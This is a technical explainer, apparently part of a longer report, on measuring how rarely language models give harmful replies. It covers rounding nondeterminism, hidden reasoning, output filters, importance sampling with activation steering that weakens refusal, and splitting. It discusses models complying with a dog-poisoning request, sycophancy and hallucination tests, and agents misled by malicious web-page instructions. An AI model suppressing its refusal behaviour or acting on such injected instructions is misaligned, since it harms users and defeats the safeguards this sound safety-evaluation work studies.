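Even with the right settings, two runs of the same model can give different probabilities, because computers round numbers. Most language models use a 16-bit number format called BF16, in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078 (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*). Because of rounding, adding the same numbers in a different order can change the sum. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an example in which adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

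A language model's outputs vary mainly because of changes in batch size, the number of requests that the server processes together. GPU programs split long sums differently for different batch sizes, so the rounding in one user's reply depends on how many other people are using the service. The article argues that a common explanation, that a GPU's many processors finish in an unpredictable order, is mostly wrong for language models, since repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave identical results.

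Thinking Machines Lab gave the open model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

Exact scoring under greedy decoding would give those eight answers a probability of zero if "Queens" had the higher logit, yet they appeared in 0.8% of runs. When two tokens nearly tie, rounding can be the only source of randomness left, so a calculated probability of zero at temperature 0 is weak evidence that a reply couldn't have happened.

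With GPU programs that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. These programs were slower in a separate test on a smaller model, taking 42 seconds for a batch of requests that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode for SGLang, a widely used program for serving models. Recording the random seed is no substitute because, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, a seed fixes the random draws but not the numerical errors in the probabilities.

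Exact scoring also introduces a small difference, because a deployed model reuses stored results for earlier tokens, while the investigator processes the whole text in a single pass. The two calculations are mathematically the same, but they can add numbers in a different order, which can change how the results are rounded.

### How much two programs disagree

The best measurements of this difference come from research on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own outputs. Developers usually generate those outputs with one program and recompute their probabilities with another, as an investigator does with a harmful reply.

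*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares the probabilities that two such programs computed for one sentence from Qwen3-8B. Most tokens had nearly the same probability in both. But after "The problem states", the generating program ranked "that" highest, while the other program gave the highest probability, about 0.56, to a colon and a line break. In a separate training experiment with a smaller model, the average gap was small, but some tokens' log-probabilities differed by nearly 1, a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

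In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran the same prompts 50 times alongside varying other requests, using four models and four types of GPU. They compared the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at each position. About 90% of these probabilities changed by less than 0.01 percentage points, and roughly 1% changed by 5 points. The changes were largest for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 and tiny near 0 and 1.

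That result concerns absolute changes, so the probabilities of rare outputs can still change by a large factor. A token whose probability doubles from 0.00005 to 0.0001 would still count among the stable 90%, but that change also doubles the probability of the whole text. The same team found that the logits varied about equally at all probabilities, which suggests that unlikely tokens have the largest relative errors.

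Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, give an exact formula for this. If two programs assign probabilities $p$ and $q$ to the same token, then

$$\frac{p}{q} = p + (1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the difference in log-odds, and the log-odds of $p$ are $\log(p/(1-p))$. For a token with a probability of 0.99, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 changes the probability by only 0.1%. For "Sure" at 0.02, it changes it by about 10%. The team measured $\varepsilon$ on about 12 million tokens per model and found that its typical size hardly depended on how likely the token was.

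The comparison covered an ordinary model and a mixture-of-experts model, in which a small component called a router sends each token through a few of many sub-networks, or experts. The factors below show how much each gap would change the probability of a very unlikely token.

| Size of the gap $\varepsilon$ | Qwen1.5-14B (ordinary) | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B (mixture of experts) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 0.10 (factor of 1.1) | 0.29 (factor of 1.3) |
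| Exceeded by 1 token in 100 | 0.34 (1.4) | 1.06 (2.9) |
| Exceeded by 1 token in 1,000 | 0.69 (2.0) | 2.04 (7.7) |

The disagreement is larger for mixture-of-experts models, partly because each expert is either chosen for a token or not. If two experts nearly tie, a rounding error can switch the token from one to the other and change everything calculated afterwards. In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that 94% of tokens went to a different set of experts in at least one layer when they ran Qwen3-30B-A3B in a second program. Recording the first program's choices of experts and forcing the second to repeat them roughly halved the average disagreement and made large gaps about ten times rarer. A company that logged these choices could let investigators do the same. Some of the disagreement has other causes.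 In the measurements by Yu and colleagues, the logits of the mixture-of-experts model varied about three times as much as the ordinary model's even at positions where both programs had picked the same experts.

These errors build up over a long reply. Ma and colleagues measured the average disagreement per token as a KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It was about 0.0015 for the mixture-of-experts model and 0.00064 for an ordinary one. Thinking Machines Lab saw about 0.001 between its own two programs. For small gaps, the KL divergence is about half the variance of the difference in log-probability. If the errors at different tokens are independent, the computed probability of a 200-token text is typically off by a factor of 2.2 for the mixture-of-experts model and 1.7 for the ordinary one. For 2,000 tokens, the factors are about 12 and 5.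 These estimates are rough because a few tokens cause much of the disagreement and their errors may be related.

Such errors usually don't matter if investigators know a failure rate only to within a factor of two. A failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of many texts, and rounding makes some of them more likely and others less likely, so much of the error cancels. An error at a token that most of the failures share doesn't cancel, but even for an unlikely token like "Sure" it would typically be about 10% in an ordinary model and a third in a mixture of experts. Comparisons between contexts are also fairly safe when the effect is large. The pest-control line made the harmful opening 50 times more likely, and if that figure were too high by a factor of two, the opening would still be 25 times more likely.

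Rounding matters when two tokens nearly tie under greedy decoding, or when a token is at the edge of a top-p cut-off, where a tiny change can reduce its probability to zero. It also matters for very long texts and for likelihood ratios close to 1. In these cases, an investigator can score the text several times with different batch sizes and programs, and report the spread. There is no simple correction for batch size. Fu and colleagues found more variation with larger batches on a single GPU, while *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports less variation with larger batches on two or four GPUs.

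The number of GPUs also affects the probability. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) compared a program that split Qwen3-8B across four GPUs with one that ran it on a single GPU. Using the same order of addition for every batch size only slightly reduced the gap between their probabilities. The programs matched exactly when the order was also the same for different numbers of GPUs.

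A more precise number format makes the calculation easier to repeat, but it doesn't necessarily bring the result closer to the deployed system's probability. If that system ran in BF16, its rounding errors were part of the computation that produced its output.

Operators often quantise a model to save memory, storing its weights with fewer bits, for example 8 instead of 16. This changes the weights slightly, and because the change is the same on every run, averaging over runs won't remove it. Li and colleagues found that the numerical gap between a training program and an 8-bit copy of the model stayed roughly constant during training. *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (2025) notes that serving programs often also store the results of earlier tokens as 8-bit numbers. An investigator therefore needs the quantised weights that the product used and its settings for stored results.

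### Hidden reasoning

Many recent models write a chain of reasoning before they answer, and products often show users only the answer. This changes what exact scoring can calculate. Many different chains could lead to the same answer, so the answer's probability is a sum over all of them:

$$p(y \mid c) = \sum_r p(r \mid c)\, p(y \mid c, r)$$

Here $y$ is the answer and $r$ is a complete chain of reasoning. If the operator kept the chain, one forward pass over the chain and the answer gives $p(r \mid c)\,p(y \mid c, r)$, the probability of that chain and that answer together. This is one term in the sum, and for a long chain it is tiny, even if the answer is "Yes" and the model gives it in half of its runs.

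Nobody can add up all the chains, but an investigator can estimate the sum by sampling. The procedure is to generate $n$ chains from the model, score the fixed answer after each one, and take the average:

$$\hat p(y \mid c) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} p(y \mid c, r_i)$$

This estimate is right on average, and it is more precise than counting how often the answer appears, because each chain contributes a probability instead of a yes or no.

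Averaging the answer's probability over sampled chains of thought works badly if only rare chains lead to that answer. Suppose that in one chain out of 1,000 the model's reasoning concludes that it should help, after which the model answers "Yes" with a probability of 0.9. After any other chain, the probability is one in a million. The true probability of "Yes" is then about 0.0009. An investigator who samples 100 chains has a 90% chance of missing the rare kind, and would then report one in a million, which is about 900 times too low. The 100 probabilities would all be similar, so the results would not reveal the mistake.

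An investigator who has the original chain can also score the opening of the answer after that chain and after a few hundred newly generated ones, to find out whether the harm came from the reasoning or from the answer. If "Sure" has a probability of 0.95 after the original chain and almost zero after the others, the original reasoning had already made compliance likely before the answer began. If the probability is low after the original chain too, the unlikely event happened in the answer itself.

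The failure rate is easier to estimate than the probability of an exact answer. Each ordinary run generates a chain and then an answer, and the judge scores only the answer, so counting failures already averages over the chains. The importance sampling methods in the next section can also treat the chain and the answer as one long output. If the company releases only a summary of the reasoning, an investigator with the weights can still generate new chains, but can't compute the probability of the original one.

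### Filters, other models and tools

Companies often put a filter in front of a model to block dangerous requests, and another behind it to block dangerous replies. If neither filter changes the text, their effect is a simple multiplication:

$$P(\text{user sees } x) = a(c)\, p(x \mid c)\, b(x, c)$$

Here $a(c)$ is the probability that the first filter lets the request through, and $b(x, c)$ is the probability that the second lets the reply through. If a filter always makes the same decision about the same text, its probability of letting a given text through is 0 or 1, and an investigator with a copy of the filter can find out which by running it once.

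The failure rate users see is the model's failure rate multiplied by the share of harmful replies that get through the filter. If a filter passes 99% of all replies but only 5% of harmful ones, and the model fails once in 1,000 runs, users see a failure once in 20,000 runs. Multiplying by 99% instead would give a rate about 20 times too high. Measuring the 5% requires harmful replies, preferably ones the model produced in the same context, because a filter may catch hand-written examples more or less often than real ones.

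The multiplication also assumes that the system stops after the filter blocks a reply. Some systems could instead generate another one. Suppose that in some context half of all replies are harmful, and the filter blocks 95% of those but no harmless ones. Without retries, 2.5% of requests end in a harmful reply. If the system retries until a reply passes the filter, the figure is $0.025/(0.025 + 0.5)$, or about 4.8%.

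A product may also use several models and send each request to one of them. Then the probability of a reply is a weighted average:

$$P(x \mid c) = \sum_m w_m(c)\, p_m(x \mid c)$$

where $w_m(c)$ is the probability that the system picks model $m$. A rarely used model can cause most of the failures. If 90% of requests go to a large model that fails once in 100,000 runs, and 10% go to a small one that fails once in 1,000, the overall rate is about 1 in 9,200, and the small model causes 92% of the failures. Holding the weights of the large model alone would give an investigator a very misleading answer. The shares may also depend on how busy the service is, so logs from the time of the incident are better than a description of how the system is supposed to work.

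Retrieval and memory add text to the context. A retrieval system adds what it finds in a collection of documents, and a memory feature adds notes from earlier conversations. If the log contains the added text, exact scoring still works, because that text is part of $c$. The result is the probability of the reply given those particular documents or notes. To estimate how often the same question leads to a failure, the investigator also has to run the search on the documents that were available at the time. With memory, the rate may differ between users who type the same words.

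Tools are harder, since the model's output affects what it reads next. An AI agent might write a search query, read the results, write some code, see an error message and try again. The probability of the whole sequence is

$$\prod_i p(a_i \mid h_i) \; \prod_i e(o_i \mid h_i, a_i)$$

where $a_i$ is what the model writes at step $i$, $h_i$ is everything before it, $o_i$ is what the tool sends back, and $e$ is the probability that the tool sends back exactly that. From a full log, an investigator can calculate the first product, which covers the model's own choices. The weights contain no information about the second.

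That is enough, for example, to learn whether a line in the system prompt made an agent's actions more likely. The investigator can score the same log with and without the line. The tool results stay fixed, and their probabilities cancel as long as the tools respond only to the model's calls, not to the prompt.

To estimate how often the agent fails, the investigator has to run the model together with its tools, or with a good simulation of them, because a different search query would have returned different pages and led to different later steps. Rerunning the real tools can be dangerous if they send emails or delete files, and it may not reproduce the incident. For example, a web page that contained a malicious instruction may have changed since.

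## Importance sampling: drawing from a model that fails more often

Importance sampling draws outputs from a proposal model that fails more often than the target model, then uses exact scoring to correct for the difference. It can cut the number of samples needed a thousandfold, but it can also give an estimate that looks precise and is badly wrong.

### Deriving the estimator

Multiplying and dividing each term in the sum for the failure rate $Q(c)$ by $q(x \mid c)$, the proposal model's probability for the same output, leaves the sum unchanged:

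$$Q(c) = \sum_x p(x \mid c)\, h(x; c) = \sum_x q(x \mid c)\, \frac{p(x \mid c)}{q(x \mid c)}\, h(x; c)$$

The ratio $w(x) = p(x \mid c)/q(x \mid c)$ is the importance weight of output $x$. The right-hand side is an average over the proposal model's outputs, so an investigator can estimate it by sampling from that model:

1. Draw $n$ outputs from the proposal model.
2. Have the judge check each one.
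3. Score each failure under both models, and divide the target model's probability by the proposal model's.
4. Add up these importance weights and divide by $n$.

In symbols,

$$\hat Q(c) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\, h(x_i; c)$$

In the dog-poisoning example, the target model began its reply with "Sure" with a probability of 0.02. Suppose a proposal model raises this to 0.5 and changes nothing else. Every reply that starts with "Sure" then has an importance weight of 0.02/0.5, or 0.04, so each failure among those replies counts as 0.04 of a failure. The weight is not extremely small, even though both models may give the full reply a probability of around 10⁻⁶⁰. The investigator doesn't have to list the possible wordings of the failure, because the proposal model generates them.

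The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions equals the true rate. For a single draw from the proposal model, the expected contribution is

$$\mathbb{E}_q[w(x)\,h(x; c)] = \sum_{x:\, q(x \mid c) > 0} q(x \mid c)\, \frac{p(x \mid c)}{q(x \mid c)}\, h(x; c) = \sum_{x:\, q(x \mid c) > 0} p(x \mid c)\, h(x; c) = Q(c)$$

and the average of $n$ such draws has the same expectation. The last step needs a condition on the proposal model's support, the set of outputs it can produce. Angell and colleagues require the proposal model to be able to produce every output that the target model can. A weaker condition is enough, as Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, state: the proposal model only has to be able to produce the target model's failures. If it can't produce some of them, the estimate omits their probability,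 however many samples the investigator draws.

A proposal model normally meets this condition unless its sampling settings cut off unlikely tokens, so the investigator should turn off top-p and top-k when sampling from it. If the deployed product uses these settings, the investigator should calculate the target model's probability $p$ with them applied, so that any output the product could never produce gets an importance weight of zero.

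### The ideal proposal

The best possible proposal model writes only failures, in the same proportions as the target model:

$$q^*(x \mid c) = \frac{p(x \mid c)\, h(x; c)}{Q(c)}$$

Every output from this model has an importance weight of $Q(c)$, so a single sample would give the failure rate exactly.

Nobody can sample directly from the ideal proposal. To pick each token, a program would need to know how likely the target model is to end in a failure from every possible partial reply. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, point out that for the empty reply this probability is the failure rate itself, which is the unknown quantity. Calculating it exactly would require summing over all possible continuations, and there are far too many. An investigator could instead get samples from the ideal proposal by running the target model and keeping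 only the failures, but at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 each sample takes 10,000 runs on average.

The ideal proposal is still useful as a standard for judging real ones. A good proposal model has to fail often, and its failures have to resemble the target model's. Yang and colleagues write the variance of the estimate in a form that separates these requirements. If the proposal model fails with probability $r$, the squared relative error is on average

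$$\frac{1}{n} \left[ \frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{\chi^2}{r} \right]$$

The first term is large when the proposal model rarely fails. The second term contains the chi-square divergence $\chi^2$, which measures how much the proposal model's mix of failures differs from the target model's. The divergence is zero when every failure has the same importance weight.

### When it works and when it misleads

Suppose a context has a failure rate of 0.0001, and the proposal model fails 30% of the time with equal importance weights. Each importance weight must then be 0.0001/0.3, or 1/3,000. An investigator who draws 500 samples can expect about 150 failures, and 150 × (1/3,000) / 500 gives 0.0001, the correct rate. The only remaining source of error is the number of failures that turn up, so the relative error is

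$$\sqrt{\frac{1 - 0.3}{500 \times 0.3}} \approx 0.068$$

or about 7%. Repeated sampling would need about 2.1 million runs to do as well.

Now suppose the target model usually refuses to explain how to poison a dog but fails in two ways. Sometimes it gives the instructions in a direct answer, and sometimes it puts them into a short story. Stories make up 90% of its failures. The proposal model gives direct answers 30% of the time but almost never writes a story.

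| Kind of failure | Rate under the target model | Rate under the proposal model | Importance weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0.00001 | 0.3 | 0.000033 |
| Story | 0.00009 | 0.0001 | 0.9 |

The total failure rate is still 0.0001, and the proposal model still fails about 30% of the time. But the result of a 500-sample run now depends almost entirely on whether a story turns up:

| Stories among the 500 samples | Chance | Typical estimate | Compared with the true rate |
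|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 0.00001 | A tenth |
| One | 4.8% | 0.0018 | 18 times |
| Two or more | 0.1% | At least 0.0036 | At least 36 times |

The estimate is still unbiased, because the rare huge overestimates exactly balance the common underestimates, but no single run gives anything close to the right answer. About 95% of runs would give a tenth of the true rate. In those runs all the importance weights would be equal, so the usual error formula would give a relative error of about 7%. The actual relative error, averaged over all possible runs, is about 400%. Reducing it to 7% would take about 1.7 million samples, nearly as many as repeated sampling needs.

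The effective sample size would mislead them too. For the failures in a run, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The measure is about 150, the number of direct answers, when a run contains no story. One story lowers it to about 1, because that sample dominates the total. An investigator therefore sees a warning only in the runs that contain a story, and the measure looks excellent in the other 95%. Yang and colleagues make the same point about $\chi^2$, which an investigator has to estimate from the proposal model's own samples. Those samples are most likely to miss the failures that contribute most to it.

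In this example, the term for how often the proposal model fails in Yang and colleagues' formula is 2.3, and the mismatch term is about 8,100. A proposal model that failed 90% of the time would hardly help if it also avoided stories.

### How many samples are enough

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, give a general answer. Let $p_F$ be the target model restricted to its failures, which is the same as the ideal proposal. The number of samples needed to estimate the failure rate to within a small relative error is roughly

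$$n \approx \exp\big(D(p_F \,\|\, q)\big), \qquad D(p_F \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p_F(x) \log \frac{p_F(x)}{q(x)}$$

where $D$ is the KL divergence between the target model's failures and the proposal model. Samples well above this size are enough, and samples well below it are likely to give an estimate that is too low. The result assumes that the logarithm of $p_F/q$ doesn't vary much from one failure to another.

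With equal importance weights, $p_F/q$ is 1/0.3 for every failure, so the threshold is about 3 samples. For repeated sampling, where the proposal model is the target model itself, the threshold is 10,000. In the example with stories, it is about 3,200. The estimate starts to work at these sample sizes, but a relative error of 7% takes many more samples.

That last figure is too low, because the ratio is 1/3 for direct answers but 9,000 for stories. Beh and colleagues replace the approximate threshold with an exact condition for a sequence of increasingly hard problems. The relative error shrinks to zero if and only if $n$ becomes large compared with $p_F/q$ for nearly all of the target model's failures. Since 90% of the failures here have a ratio of 9,000, the investigator needs many times 9,000 samples. A set of 90,000 would contain about nine stories and give a relative error of about 30%.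 *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) derives requirements from other measures of mismatch, including the chi-square divergence, which is about 8,100 here between the target model's failures and the proposal model.

An investigator can't use any of these formulas to choose the number of samples in advance, because they all involve an average over the target model's failures, which the investigator doesn't have. Chatterjee and Diaconis acknowledge this limitation of their own theorem. They also prove that the error estimated from the samples can't show whether enough have been drawn. For any tolerance, there is a sample size at which the estimated variance will probably fall below it, whatever the problem, even though some problems need far more samples. The sample size in their proof is around 10³⁰³ for a tolerance of 0.1, so the theorem exposes a flaw in the test's logic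 more than it describes ordinary runs. However, the same failure occurs with 500 samples in the example with stories.

### Building a proposal from the target model

A proposal model for a chatbot has to produce replies that the chatbot could plausibly have produced, so the natural starting point is the chatbot itself. The simplest change is to its context, such as adding an instruction that makes the failure more likely. The importance weight of each sampled reply is then the likelihood ratio from exact scoring, which is the reply's probability given the original context divided by its probability given the altered one.

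Angell and colleagues change the model's internal calculations with a technique called activation steering. As a model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. Some patterns in these numbers are associated with particular behaviours, such as refusing a request. Steering strengthens or weakens such a pattern while the model runs, without further training. For harmful requests, the team weakened a pattern associated with refusal. A strength setting controls how far the steered model departs from the original. A higher setting produces more failures but makes them less like the original model's.

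They then bring the steered model closer to the target in two ways. One is mixing. At each token, the program averages the two models' probabilities:

$$q_{\text{mix}}(x_t) = (1 - \alpha)\, q_{\text{steered}}(x_t) + \alpha\, p(x_t)$$

With any $\alpha$ above zero, the proposal model can write anything that the target model can, which guarantees the support condition. It also limits the importance weight, but the limit is loose for long replies. Each token's ratio can be at most $1/\alpha$, so with $\alpha$ at one half the limit is 32 after five tokens and about 10⁶⁰ after 200. Dorman and colleagues describe a mixture over whole outputs, in which the program chooses one model for each reply. If it picks the target model a tenth of the time, no importance weight can exceed 10, whatever the reply's length. The investigator then does little worse than repeated sampling with a tenth as many samples,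 however poor the steered model is. This wouldn't fix the example with stories, where the largest importance weight is already only 0.9.

The other way is switching, where the program samples the first few tokens from the steered model and the rest from the target model. The later tokens multiply the importance weight by exactly 1 because they come from the target model itself, and leaving them out of the ratio avoids rounding errors. Switching suits failures that depend on how a reply starts. Once the dog-poisoning reply had begun with "Sure", the target model was fairly likely to carry on without steering.

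### Choosing the settings

The steering strength, the mixing fraction and the switching point give a large grid of possible proposal models. Angell and colleagues choose among them with the cross-entropy method, a standard technique that looks for the proposal with the smallest KL divergence from the ideal one. This is the same divergence that sets Chatterjee and Diaconis's sample size. Removing the parts that don't depend on the settings $\phi$ leaves

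$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = - \sum_x p(x \mid c)\, h(x; c) \log q_\phi(x \mid c)$$

and the best settings make this as small as possible. In practice:

1. Draw a batch of outputs, picking settings at random from the grid for each one.
2. Keep the failures and calculate their importance weights.
3. For each combination of settings, score the same failures and take the average of their log-probabilities, counting each in proportion to its importance weight.
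4. Choose the combination with the highest average.

The third step takes one forward pass per failure and no new sampling, so trying many settings takes fairly little compute. The team searched on a tenth of the requests, then used a single proposal model for all of them. In a test with 500 samples per request, this model had a lower mean squared error for every target model than the alternatives with various steering strengths.

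The search can only learn from failures that some candidate has produced. If no candidate writes stories, the settings that score best will be those that suit direct answers. Yang and colleagues object that the method also needs examples of the failure before it starts, to find the steering pattern and to tune the settings, and that for a very rare failure these may be as hard to collect as the estimate is to make. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), who developed a rival method, warn in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* that methods with a proposal model may break down if the definition of failure changes.

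### Results on five models

Angell and colleagues tested the method on the five open-weight models and 313 harmful requests from their 10,000-answer experiment. They drew 1,000 samples per request from the proposal model and compared each estimate with the failure rate among the 10,000 ordinary answers. Most estimates roughly agreed with these reference rates. With equal numbers of samples, importance sampling came closer to the reference rates than repeated sampling did. It also gave a non-zero failure rate for more requests, even with 500 samples per request compared with 1,000 for repeated sampling.

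They also looked at harmless but leading questions. Some invited sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. In one, the user said that nine-to-five jobs are outdated and asked the model to agree. Others invited hallucination, or made-up facts, such as a question about the mating habits of the Pacific Tree Octopus, an animal that doesn't exist. Each trait had 20 questions. The team tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. An answer counted as a failure if it scored at least 50 out of 100 for both the trait and coherence, so that gibberish from an over-steered model wouldn't count.

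Importance sampling was at least as accurate as repeated sampling at every sample size. Its advantage was larger for sycophancy, which was much rarer than hallucination in both models. The theory predicts this, since repeated sampling works well enough when failures are common.

The team concludes from these comparisons that importance sampling matches repeated sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples are enough to estimate failure rates of around 1 in 10,000. The saving in computing time is likely to be smaller, because mixing requires running both models at every token and the search for good settings needs additional samples.

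### What the comparison left out

The reference rates are imprecise for rare failures. At a true rate of 1 in 10,000, a set of 10,000 answers contains one failure on average. If it contains exactly one, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval runs from about 0.025 to 5.6 in 10,000. An estimate could therefore be wrong by a factor of ten or more and still be consistent with the reference. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that their references are less reliable at very low rates.

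They also left out every request that produced no failure in 10,000 answers. This removed almost no requests for Llama-3.2-1B, but about 73% for Phi-4 and about 82% for Olmo-3-7B. The comparison for Olmo-3-7B, the safest model, therefore used only about 56 of the 313 requests, the ones on which it failed most often. It mostly left out the rarest failures, for which an investigator most needs importance sampling.

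Because the published comparison left these requests out, it also can't show whether importance sampling greatly overestimated their failure rates. A request with no failures in 10,000 answers probably has a failure rate below 3 in 10,000, so an estimate of 1 in 100 would almost certainly be wrong.

Some of the estimates are far too small for the team to check. For a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, they estimate Phi-4's failure rate at 5.0 × 10⁻¹². Repeated sampling would take 200 billion runs on average to produce one such failure. The figure may be correct, but it would also come out this small if the proposal model had produced only failures that Phi-4 almost never writes and missed the more likely ones. A slight rewording of the same request had an estimated rate of 1.5 in 1,000, about 300 million times higher, which is possible but at least a reason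 for suspicion.

For Qwen2.5-7B, the estimate for the same request was zero, which is weaker evidence of a low failure rate than a zero from repeated sampling. If 500 ordinary answers contain no failure, the model's failure rate is probably below 0.6%. When the 500 outputs come from a steered model instead, that limit applies only to the steered model, and the target model could fail more often in ways that steering suppresses.

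For each request, the team took the wording with the highest estimated failure rate and drew 200 answers from the target model. The results broadly agreed with the estimates, which supports using the method to find risky wordings. This check doesn't test the very small estimates, and the comparison again excluded zeros.

On this evidence, the method works reasonably well on small models for failure rates down to about 1 in 10,000. Below that, an estimate is best read as the rate of only the kinds of failure the proposal model found.

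### Training a proposal model

Yang and colleagues try to reach much rarer events by training the proposal model. They start with a copy of the target model and adjust its weights step by step to make the event more likely. Because the event is too rare to learn from directly, they use a surrogate score that the program can calculate for any output and that tends to rise as the output gets closer to the event. A penalty keeps the copy close to the target model, and the program strengthens this penalty when the effective sample size falls too low. The penalty has to be weak enough for the event to become more common, but if it is too weak, the copy learns only a few ways to produce the event and the estimates come out far too low.

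The surrogate can safely be too broad. If it also rewards harmless outputs, the judge rejects them and the investigator only wastes some samples. But if it misses a kind of failure, the proposal model may stop producing that kind, and the penalty can't restore it. A surrogate that rewarded direct answers but not stories would recreate the problem in the earlier example.

The main tests of the method measured how often a particular token appears somewhere in a generated text. This isn't a safety failure, but ordinary runs can provide a precise reference rate for it, even when it is as rare as one in a billion. At every step, the model gives the token a probability even if it picks another one, and adding up these probabilities gives the reference rate. For events with rates between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as repeated sampling, with training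 included.

The individual estimates were still rough. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, 95% of estimates for events rarer than 10⁻⁷ fell within about 1.2 orders of magnitude (a factor of 16) of the true rate on average. That may be enough to distinguish one in a million from one in a billion. But the texts were at most 50 tokens long, and the surrogate was unusually good because the model outputs the token's probability directly. For an event such as "the reply would help someone poison a dog", nobody has a score known to cover every way a reply could help.

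### Reasoning, conversations and tools

Importance sampling extends easily to models that reason before they answer. The program treats the chain of reasoning $r$ and the answer $y$ as one output and calculates

$$w = \frac{p(r, y \mid c)}{q(r, y \mid c)}$$

The judge can still look only at the answer.

In a conversation or an agent's run, the model's outputs $a_i$ alternate with responses $o_i$ from a user or a tool. With $h_i$ again standing for everything before step $i$, and $e$ for the probability of each response, the importance weight of the whole run is

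$$\frac{\prod_i p(a_i \mid h_i)\, e(o_i \mid h_i, a_i)}{\prod_i q(a_i \mid h_i)\, e(o_i \mid h_i, a_i)} = \prod_i \frac{p(a_i \mid h_i)}{q(a_i \mid h_i)}$$

The probabilities of outside responses cancel in the importance weight because a user or tool responds to the same text in the same way, whichever model wrote it. Suppose an agent takes three steps, and the target model is half as likely as the proposal model to write the first, 0.04 times as likely to write the second and equally likely to write the third. The importance weight is then 0.5 × 0.04 × 1 = 0.02, whatever the tools returned.

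Angell and colleagues give the formula for conversations and suggest using a simulated user, but limited computing power meant they tested only single replies from models without reasoning. The cancellation doesn't make a simulation accurate. If the simulated user gives up after one refusal and real users ask three times, the estimate will apply only to the simulated user. Running real tools is also riskier than in an ordinary rerun, since the proposal model may delete files more often.

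A proposal model makes failure more likely only by changing the model's own choices. If an agent fails only when a search returns a page with a malicious instruction, and this happens once in 10,000 searches, steering the model won't make the page appear more often. In a simulation, the investigator can show the page more often and multiply the importance weight by the ratio of the page's real frequency to its simulated frequency. The probabilities of events outside the model then no longer cancel in the weight, so the investigator has to estimate how common such pages are.

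### Why long outputs are harder

The importance weight of a reply is a product of one ratio per token, so small differences between the models compound. Suppose the logarithm of each token's ratio has a standard deviation of 0.1, so that the ratio itself varies by about 10%, and the ratios are independent across tokens. The effective sample size is then about $e^{-0.01\,T}$ times the number of failures drawn, where $T$ is the number of tokens.

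| Tokens from the proposal model | Effective share of the failures | Failures needed to equal 100 equally weighted ones |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 270 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 15,000 |
| 2,000 | 0.0000002% | 49 billion |

Real tokens aren't independent, so these figures are only a guide, but the growth is exponential in any setting like this. In one example, Chatterjee and Diaconis in effect use tosses of a fair coin to estimate a quantity for a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. Their formula puts the required sample size at about 3,700 for 100 tosses and about 14 million for 200. In their experiment with 100 tosses, the error estimated from the samples stayed fairly small throughout and was a poor guide to the actual error.

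Switching back to the target model avoids most of this growth, because only the steered tokens add to the variance. A 2,000-token reply with five steered tokens is no harder in this respect than a five-token reply. Steering only the opening works if the failure depends on it, but an agent may make its decisive mistake on the fortieth step, after thousands of tokens of ordinary work. In that case, the investigator could let the target model run normally and steer it only at decisions, such as just before a command that changes files. The estimate stays unbiased under any fixed rule for when to steer, as long as the rule uses only the text so far and the program records the probability with which it drew each token. But the investigator has to know where the dangerous decisions are, and a failure that builds up through many slightly unlikely steps has no single point at which to steer.

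## Splitting and Markov chain methods: reaching a rare failure in stages

Importance sampling makes failures more common by changing the model that writes the text. In basic splitting, the unchanged target model writes every token, and a program pauses generation at intervals to copy the partial outputs that look closest to a failure and drop some of the others. Markov chain methods start from a finished output and repeatedly rewrite parts of it. Some versions of splitting and of Markov chain methods never use the model's probabilities.

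### A rare event as a product of common ones

Suppose a reply can fail only by passing a series of milestones, each of which requires the one before. For poisoning instructions, these might be agreeing to help, naming a poison and giving a dose. If $E_1, \dots, E_m$ are the milestones and $E_m$ is the failure itself, the failure rate is

$$Q(c) = P(E_1)\, P(E_2 \mid E_1) \cdots P(E_m \mid E_{m-1})$$

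Each factor can be large even when the product is tiny. Five factors of 0.1 give a failure rate of 1 in 100,000.

In the ideal case, the investigator makes 1,000 independent draws at each stage, every one of them from outputs that have already passed the previous milestone. About 100 draws pass each time, and the product of the five observed fractions is the estimate. The squared relative errors of the stages approximately add up, so the relative error of the product is

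$$\sqrt{5 \times \frac{1 - 0.1}{1000 \times 0.1}} = \sqrt{0.045} \approx 0.21$$

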